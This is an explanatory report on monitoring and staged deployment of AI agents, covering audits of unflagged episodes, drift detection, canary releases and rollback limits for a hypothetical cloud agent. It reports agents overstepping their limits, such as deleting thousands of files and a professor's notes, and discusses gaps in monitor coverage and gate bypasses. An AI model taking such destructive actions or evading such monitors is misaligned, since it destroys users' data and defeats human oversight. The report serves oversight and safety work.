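Coverage also depends on which traffic the company counts. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports a later METR estimate that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex was eligible for monitoring in summer 2026. For agents that used OpenAI's Responses API with models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimated share was only about 75% to 94%. A clean monitoring record is not evidence about agents whose traffic never reaches the monitor.

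The system has changed since then. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Probes read the model's internal activity, a model reviews the conversation, and automated investigators look further before people respond. OpenAI says it evaluates the monitors using recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic, among other methods.

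### Auditing what the monitor didn't flag

To find out what a monitor misses on real work, reviewers have to examine a random sample of the episodes it didn't flag. If they review only flagged episodes, they can find false alarms but not the problems the monitor missed.

Suppose the cloud company's monitor flags 1,000 of the year's 52,000 tickets, and staff confirm that 200 of the flagged tickets broke company policy. Auditors then read 1,000 of the other 51,000 tickets, chosen at random, and find four more violations. At that rate, the unflagged tickets would contain about 204 violations, and the monitor would have caught roughly half of the total. Because the auditors found only four, the 95% interval for missed violations runs from about 56 to about 520, so the monitor's catch rate could be anywhere from 28% to 78%.

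Destroyed data is harder to audit for because it is rare. If auditors read 3,000 random unflagged tickets and find no loss, the upper bound on the rate of missed losses is 0.1%, or about 51 a year. They could learn more by concentrating on the tickets where a loss is most likely. If 5,000 of the unflagged tickets involved a deletion, and auditors read 3,000 of those without finding a loss, they could be 95% confident that no more than three of the 5,000 destroyed data. They would still need a smaller random sample of the other 46,000, in case the agent can destroy data in ways that don't look like a deletion.

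A pilot audit can show where to focus the remaining checks. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) applies this idea to labels that a language model assigned to LinkedIn records. In a pilot of 350 records, missed cases accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias caused by labeling errors, so the method directs the next round of checking to records the model hadn't flagged. In a simulation where false alarms were more common, it directed a later round to the flagged records instead.

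Human auditors also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read 80 of the coffee brand's conversations without seeing the judge's scores. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so they found 16 between them. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and their formula gives 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 conversations with defects. That is probably too low, because a defect that one reader overlooks is likely to be hard for the other to spot.

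Auditors can discover their own errors as well as the monitor's. *Soei* (2026) used a set of rules to label whether coding agents had checked their work after their last edit. For each version of the rules, the first author read the agent's actions in 30 random episodes with a given label to see whether the label was right. The audits led to several changes to the rules and exposed two of the author's own misreadings. Thirty episodes are enough to find common errors, but if all 30 labels are right, the error rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

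The company must also use the same review standard in every audit. *One note in three* (2026) reports on three AI products that write up medical consultations. The share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. If the cloud company's auditors become stricter in June, the company can't tell from a rise in violations that month whether the agent's behavior changed.

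### Detecting drift

In drift detection, the company chooses a measure, works out its normal range and investigates when the measure later falls outside that range. This detects changes over time, but doesn't show whether any particular episode was harmful.

If the cloud agent normally deletes a volume on 5% of tickets, it does so about 50 times a week. With only random variation, most weeks would have between 36 and 64 deletions, so a week with 90 is worth investigating. A rise from 5% to 6% would usually go unnoticed in a single week but would stand out over ten weeks, when there would be about 600 deletions instead of 500.

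An alert shows only that something changed, and the cause may just be that customers sent more disk-cleanup tickets. An agent that has made the same mistake since its first day will cause no alert.

Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes seven kinds of production failure in which the usual measures looked healthy. Four of them show what a company might watch instead:

| Failure | What looked normal | What revealed it | Delay |
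|---|---|---|---|
| A system chose the wrong one of two similar clients, and every later step used that client's profile | Checks on each step | Unusual patterns in later decisions | Several days |
| A tool timed out and returned old or default values | Error logs | Slow tool responses coinciding with changed decisions | Not reported |
| Recommendations became repetitive | Accuracy and click rates | A check on the variety of results | One to two weeks |
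| A ranking system pursued clicks at the expense of useful content | Clicks, which rose | Fewer returning users | Several weeks |

The case of the tool that returned old values is the most relevant to the cloud company, whose agent could delete a volume in use if it received an incomplete list of servers. The logs would show only successful calls, but the company could track the share of responses with missing fields. In Pandey's simulation of such a failure, that share rose from 4% to 22% while accuracy fell from 87% to 86%.

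Pandey publishes no production data, and several of the systems described recommend or rank content rather than act as agents. The experiments use synthetic data built to include each failure, so they show that the measures can work but not how often they would work in production.

Pandey uses entropy, which measures how evenly outputs are spread across categories, as an early warning that outputs are becoming repetitive. This measure can mislead. In the simulation, the number of categories fell from 20 to 8 in the third week, and entropy fell too. In the fourth week there were still only 8 categories, but entropy rose to 0.973, slightly above its level in the healthy first week. Counting the categories would have shown that the outputs still covered fewer of them than at the start.

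Anthropic has documented two declines in quality that its tests missed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025. On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September.

Benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks had not caught the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault in a small share of traffic also barely changes the average. If an error affects 0.8% of requests and cuts their success rate from 80% to 40%, the overall rate falls by only 0.3 percentage points. Comparing the two groups of servers would reveal the difference much sooner. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

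The following spring, tests missed another decline in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April 2026. One was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. The change had passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff.

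Another change was an instruction to the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of testing showed no decline, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. In both years, user complaints prompted the investigation, though Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from routine complaints.

These problems reduced quality, and Anthropic doesn't report that they destroyed anyone's data. But if the cloud agent lost its reason for keeping a volume, that could be as dangerous as losing a rule during compaction. So the company should track results separately for long, idle and resumed sessions.

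### Privacy and outside access

Audits and investigations require people to read logs, which often contain customers' private data. During the 2025 incident, Anthropic's privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. In OpenAI's system, as Tarre described it in March, people saw only interactions that the monitor had flagged. That protects employees' privacy, but applied strictly, the rule would prevent people from auditing unflagged episodes.

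The cloud company could ask customers for permission to audit their tickets, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. It could instead give auditors only the tool calls and backup records, with customers' content removed. The auditors could then tell whether the agent deleted a volume that had no backup, but not whether it had misunderstood the customer's request.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of access to OpenAI's code, monitor settings and staff, much more than outsiders usually get. The work led to a 61-page report for OpenAI, but the public received only a short summary. Cross notes that the evaluators haven't verified OpenAI's fixes.

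Developers can also choose to publish incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* accompanied six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026. Such reports help other companies decide what to look for, but outsiders cannot calculate an incident rate from them without knowing how much the agents were used, how many incidents the monitors missed and how many OpenAI chose not to publish.

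A customer can't check Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate against Anthropic's logs. But the cloud company can measure how well the gate performs on the company's own work. The company can count false alarms in a labelled random sample of tool calls, and count misses by planting dangerous commands in a replica.

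## Staged deployment

Monitoring finds problems only after the agent has started work, so the cloud-operations company also has to decide how much work to give it at first. In a staged deployment, the operator increases an agent's exposure or permissions only after gathering evidence that the operator specified in advance. The operator can adjust two things separately:

- **Traffic** is the share of tickets the agent handles, such as 5%, then 25%, then all of them.
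- **Permission** is what the agent may do on each ticket. It may only read, propose changes for staff to carry out, act with a person's approval, or act alone.

Staged releases of ordinary software mostly control how much traffic the new version receives. For an agent, what it is permitted to do often matters more than how much traffic it handles. A read-only agent can work through every ticket without deleting anything, unless it finds stray credentials that give it more access, while an agent that acts without human approval could destroy a customer's data on its first ticket.

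Most published agents for cloud operations have few permissions. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian et al., 2026) audits 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only advise a person, six investigate without changing anything, and two can make changes. Neither has evidence from a controlled comparison in production, so a company whose agent deletes storage volumes on its own has little published experience to learn from.

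The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work that people and agents share, has similar levels of permission. It recommends promoting an agent based on evidence such as how often staff override it, how often incidents occur and which tasks it has covered. It lets each operator set the thresholds.

### The canary method

Google's *Canarying Releases*, part of its guidance on site reliability, describes the classical method:

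1. Engineers send a small share of traffic to the new version (the canary) and leave the rest on the old one (the control).
2. They compare the two on a few measures that reflect problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses.
3. If the canary is clearly worse, they pause and roll back. Otherwise they move to a larger share.

In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, it raises the failure rate of the whole service by only 1 percentage point. Limiting its traffic protects users but makes the fault hard to see in the overall figures, so engineers need to measure each version separately.

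Google warns against replacing the old version completely and comparing results from before and after. After a Monday release, this might mean comparing weekend use with weekday use. The cloud company should instead assign customers at random to the two versions. It should assign whole customers rather than single tickets, because a permission that the new agent widens on one ticket could affect what the old agent does on the next. The canary must also last at least as long as a task takes, which means at least three days for a three-day migration.

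Engineers use a canary to detect serious harm and stop it, whereas they use an A/B test to find which version performs better on average. Both methods compare two groups, and Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* explains that a canary is too small for subtle comparisons but large enough to reveal a fivefold rise in crashes. The cloud company would need about 3,800 tickets per version for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 97% to 98% of tickets resolved.

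### What a 50-ticket canary can detect

If the company gives its new agent 5% of tickets for a week, the agent handles 50. The chance that at least one of them shows a given kind of failure is 1 − (1 − rate)^50:

| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 50 tickets |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

Although the canary would almost certainly expose Google's faulty version, it would almost certainly miss an agent that destroys data once in 10,000 tickets. At 50 tickets a week, the company would wait more than 11 years for a 95% chance of seeing one such event. Google's calculation covers only availability and, according to a footnote, leaves out incidents such as data leaks.

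A canary limits the harm from rare failures even when it handles too few tickets to detect them. If 1 in 10,000 tickets leads to a harmful event, the expected number of events is 0.005 in a week of 50 tickets, compared with 0.1 in a week of 1,000.

### How fast exposure can grow

After *n* clean tickets, the upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/*n*. At that rate, the next *n* tickets would bring about three harmful events, and the next 10*n* would bring about 30. A company that moves from 50 clean tickets to a stage of 500 therefore can't rule out a rate of harm that would cause about 30 harmful events in that stage.

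The true rate may be far below the bound. Under a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the chance that the next *t* tickets are clean after *n* clean ones is about *n*/(*n* + *t*), as in Littlewood and Strigini's formula. That chance is one half when *t* equals *n* and about 9% when *t* is 10*n*. For a 90% chance of a clean stage, the company could add only about one ticket for every nine it has already completed safely.

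Under this prior, an agent with 50 clean tickets has about a 5% chance of reaching 1,000 without a harmful event, whether the company gets there in one step or ten. Smaller stages do, however, reduce the number of further events before somebody stops the agent. Suppose an agent destroys data on 1% of tickets, and staff take two weeks to notice the first loss. The agent would cause about one more loss at 50 tickets a week, and about 20 more at 1,000 a week. The company should therefore make each stage long enough for harm to come to light, even if it collects the planned number of tickets sooner.

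### Building confidence from early operation

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) examines how much further a self-driving vehicle can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit.

The assessor starts with a probability *P* that the system has no fault capable of causing the accident. If there is such a fault, nobody knows its failure rate *q*. Applied to tickets, the confidence that the next *t* will be safe after *n* clean ones is at least:

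**[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+t)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]**

The method uses the failure rate *q* that gives the lowest probability of completing the next *t* runs without failure, given *n* past runs without one. This worst case lies between the extremes, because a system with a high failure rate would probably have failed already and one with a very low rate probably won't fail soon. If the prior probability *P* that the system never fails is 90% and *t* is five times *n*, the lowest probability is 94%.

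The starting belief makes an enormous difference. After 5,000 clean tickets, these are the numbers of further tickets for which the company could be 95% confident of no harm:

| Starting belief that the system can't cause the harm | Further tickets |
|---|---|
| 92% | 25,000 |
| 82% | 5,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 7% | 200 |

Growth uses up this allowance faster. The 25,000 tickets would last 100 weeks at 250 a week, but only 25 weeks at 1,000 a week. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles safely for two years, and that record supports another ten years at the same scale. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the period shrinks to about 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period stays above 15 months.

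The calculation holds only if trials are independent and equally risky, the system and its use don't change, and there are good grounds for the starting belief. It no longer applies after a single accident. Bishop and colleagues consider a high starting belief plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled environment, but not generally for complex control software that relies on machine learning. Here too, the method suits the cloud company's deletion gate but not its language model.

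Remaining doubt about a system's reliability can account for most of its estimated risk. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) imagines being 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions, while allowing a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. The overall probability of an accident is then about 1 in 1,000 per mission, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance of the higher failure rate.

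### Checking the results every day

A team running a canary deployment is likely to check its dashboard every day. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of error at a single sample size chosen in advance. If the team can stop on any day when the result looks convincing, each check increases the chance that it will mistake random variation for a real effect.

*AV-AIVAT* (2026) measured the effect of repeated checking on simulated poker results whose true average was zero. The software checked an ordinary confidence interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero. It wrongly found a nonzero average in 61% of 2,000 simulations, and half of those false findings came within 59 hands.

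Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, developed p-values that remain valid whenever a user stops an A/B test. Such sequential methods demand stronger evidence in exchange for allowing repeated checks. The cloud company could build a simple one for unresolved tickets. Suppose the old agent leaves 3% unresolved, and the company wants to detect a rise to 6%:

1. The score starts at 1.
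2. For every unresolved ticket, the software multiplies the score by 0.06/0.03, or 2. For every resolved ticket, it multiplies the score by 0.94/0.97, or about 0.97.
3. The company rolls back the new version if the score ever reaches 20.

If the new agent leaves no more than 3% of tickets unresolved, the expected score never exceeds 1, no matter when the team stops. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. In general, for scores of this kind, known as e-processes, a threshold of 1/α keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α (*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, 2026). After 50 tickets, the score would be about 16 with six unresolved and about 33 with seven.

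*Let Them Peek* (2026), from Meta, considers an alternative, group sequential tests, in which the team plans a limited number of interim checks. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) adds a rule for ending a canary once any remaining difference is too small to matter. The chosen method is still worth checking. In the poker simulation, one always-valid method gave no false alarms, but another, which relies on a large-sample approximation, had a false alarm rate of 10.4%.

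Daily checks cause less trouble when the company approves an agent only after a fixed number of clean tickets and rejects it at the first harmful event, because checking early then gives the agent no extra chance of approval. Restarting the count after a failure does give it another chance. An agent that destroys data once in 1,000 tickets has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 clean replica tests. If engineers restart the count after each failure without fixing the cause, and allow ten attempts, the chance of approval rises to 40%.

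### What rollback can't restore

Rolling back an agent restores its software, but not everything the agent has changed:

| What the new version changed | Does restoring the old version undo it? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Its own instructions and settings | Yes | |
| Its saved memory | Only if the company also restores an earlier copy | A snapshot taken before release |
| A customer's volume, by deleting it | No | A delayed deletion or a separate backup |
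| A customer's expectations, by sending an email | No | A correction |
| The company's bank balance, by placing an order | No | A refund, if the seller agrees |

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before release and treating rollback as a recovery procedure that needs testing. Sending a small share of live traffic to a new version may be enough for an agent that summarises documents, but Lonkar suggests that a shadow run or an approval step may be more suitable for one that modifies records.

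The company can also limit how many resources the agent may affect. In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. That is about 466 files a second, too fast for a person to intervene. A limit of 100 deletions an hour, enforced outside the agent, would have stopped it within a quarter of a second. The cloud agent normally deletes about ten volumes per working day, so a limit of 20 a day would rarely interrupt its work. The agent could still delete the wrong volume, but the limit would restrict the damage from a repeated mistake.

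Delaying a deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. If they take 30 days on average to notice a loss, as in the earlier example of delayed harm, a 48-hour hold would save only about 6% of wrongly deleted volumes, while a 30-day hold would save 63%. The longer hold costs more in storage, and it can't help when a full disk must be cleared immediately.

Backups need to be stored where the agent can't delete them. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Claude deleted a Chicago law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes in November while renumbering pages. The files were recoverable only because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't delete. PocketOS's backups, by contrast, were on the volume its agent deleted. The cloud company should keep backups in a separate account whose credentials the agent can't obtain, and regularly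 test that they can be restored.

The remaining safeguard is human approval for actions nobody can reverse. The company should ask for it rarely, because people approve frequent requests by habit, as Anthropic's paid testers showed. Anthropic also found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the difference suggests that people still examine larger decisions. A person can reasonably review ten deletions a working day, each with its backup status and last use, but not a million tool calls a year.

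### How users extend autonomy in practice

Many users give agents more freedom without any formal plan. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on its API:

| Measure in Claude Code | Earlier or less experienced | Later or more experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions) |
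| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | about 9% (experienced users) |
| Length of the longest 1 in 1,000 turns | under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | over 45 minutes (January 2026) |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the growth in uninterrupted work came from a small number of ambitious uses. This growth continued smoothly through several model releases. Anthropic argues that better models alone would have produced sudden jumps, and suggests that growing trust, harder tasks and product improvements all contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

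The rise in automatic approval may partly reflect which users kept using Claude Code. The figures cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study was published in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have disliked the setting all along but taken a while to change it.

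Anthropic sees the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic therefore warns against rules that require a person to approve every action.

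This argument is good when the work is slow and reversible. But interruption is useless against a single request that deletes a volume, and a user's experience provides little evidence of rare harm. Someone who has seen no disaster in 750 sessions can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 250. That user has mostly learned how often the agent succeeds. In the API data, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so a user could gain a lot of experience without seeing many of the actions that matter most.

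By August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic then made auto mode the default on most plans, after testing whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission requests. This comparison brings the rollout closer to release by stated criteria, because others can examine it and object. Enterprise customers initially had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. The announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic set numerical thresholds before seeing the results.

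Written criteria can also fail if the measurements behind them are wrong. Lonkar simulated an automatic judge that scored harmful updates 0.25 too high, which made them look like improvements. A rule that used the judge's uncorrected scores accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. A rule that corrected the scores against a more reliable procedure accepted none. But when the sample used for the correction showed a bias of only 0.05, the corrected rule accepted a harmful update in every campaign. Lonkar hasn't tested the method on a real agent, but the same risk applies to any company that relies on a model judge to decide whether to proceed.

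### How much evidence survives an upgrade

An agent's clean record applies only to the model, harness and permissions it ran with. If any of these change, the earlier results provide a baseline but don't replace new tests. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a company that reruns its full set of evaluations before changing models and then gives the new version 1% to 5% of traffic.

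*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example of what old evidence can add when a self-driving vehicle moves to conditions where adverse scenarios are less common. The assessors start 80% confident in the vehicle's safety. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, their confidence is 84.4% if they ignore the old record. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9%. Further old evidence adds very little, while new evidence has a larger effect.

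Even that gain depends on having reason to think the change made the system safer. The cloud company rarely has one for a new model, which might resolve more tickets but also delete things more readily. Its evidence about the gate, the deletion limit and the backups is much more likely to remain valid, because an engineer can confirm that those parts haven't changed. A change to the harness could invalidate even this evidence if it gives the agent a token that bypasses the gate.

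Small losses can also add up over repeated upgrades. Suppose the company accepts any new version whose ticket resolution rate is at most 1 percentage point below the previous version's. After ten upgrades, the rate could fall from 97% to 87% even though every version passed. Lonkar proposes comparing every candidate with a fixed reference version. When the company replaces the reference, it tests the new reference directly against the old one and adds the permitted loss to a running total.

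### A release plan for the cloud-operations agent

Zhao, Qian and colleagues recommend starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to test. The cloud company's plan could do this by leaving deletions until last:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Tickets | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Inspect systems, while the harness records its intended changes without running them | All, for 3 weeks (3,000) | Engineers review every intended deletion, about 150, and find none that would have destroyed data |
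| 2. Propose | Suggest changes for staff to carry out | 25%, for 2 weeks (500) | Staff reject fewer than 2% of proposals, and none because of a risk to data |
| 3. Act with approval | Make each change after a person approves it | 5%, then 25%, for 2 weeks each (600) | Staff refuse no change because of a risk to data, and the score for unresolved tickets stays below 20 |
| 4. Act alone, except for deletions | Make reversible changes freely, but ask before deleting | 5%, 25%, then all, for 2 weeks each (2,600) | No harmful event has appeared 30 days after the last ticket, and 300 test restores have succeeded |
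| 5. Delete alone | Delete up to 20 volumes a day through the gate, with a 30-day hold | 5%, 25%, then all, for 2 weeks each (2,600) | The company reviews the permission every three months |

The 3,000 tickets in stage 1 and the 300 restores in stage 4 provide the evidence for the earlier calculation, which considered the agent and its backups together. If the engineers recognise every dangerous deletion and the two kinds of failure are independent, customers would permanently lose data at most about once every two years. The 30-day hold should make such losses even less frequent.

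The plan also says what happens when something goes wrong and who decides:

| Trigger | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The agent destroys customer data or uses a credential meant for another purpose | It loses all write access, and returns to stage 1 once engineers have found the cause | The on-call engineer stops it; the head of reliability approves a restart |
| The score for unresolved tickets reaches 20 | Staff or the previous version take over its tickets | On-call engineer |
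| The agent reaches its daily deletion limit | The harness refuses further deletions until someone reviews that day's | Storage team |
| A test restore fails | All deletions stop | Head of storage |
| The model, harness, permissions or backup policy changes | The agent returns to stage 1, unless the plan already names a later stage for that change | Release manager |

The on-call engineer can stop the agent without asking anyone, and the release manager can't overrule that decision. Nobody changes the agent's instructions or tools during a stage, because the evidence already collected would then be about a different system. The company keeps a cumulative score across the steps within a stage, so that poor early results still count when the share of traffic grows.

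The five stages take about 25 weeks, including the 30-day wait. A company that switched models every two months would never reach stage 5 under this plan. It could keep each model longer, or stay at stage 4 and have staff approve about ten deletions a day.
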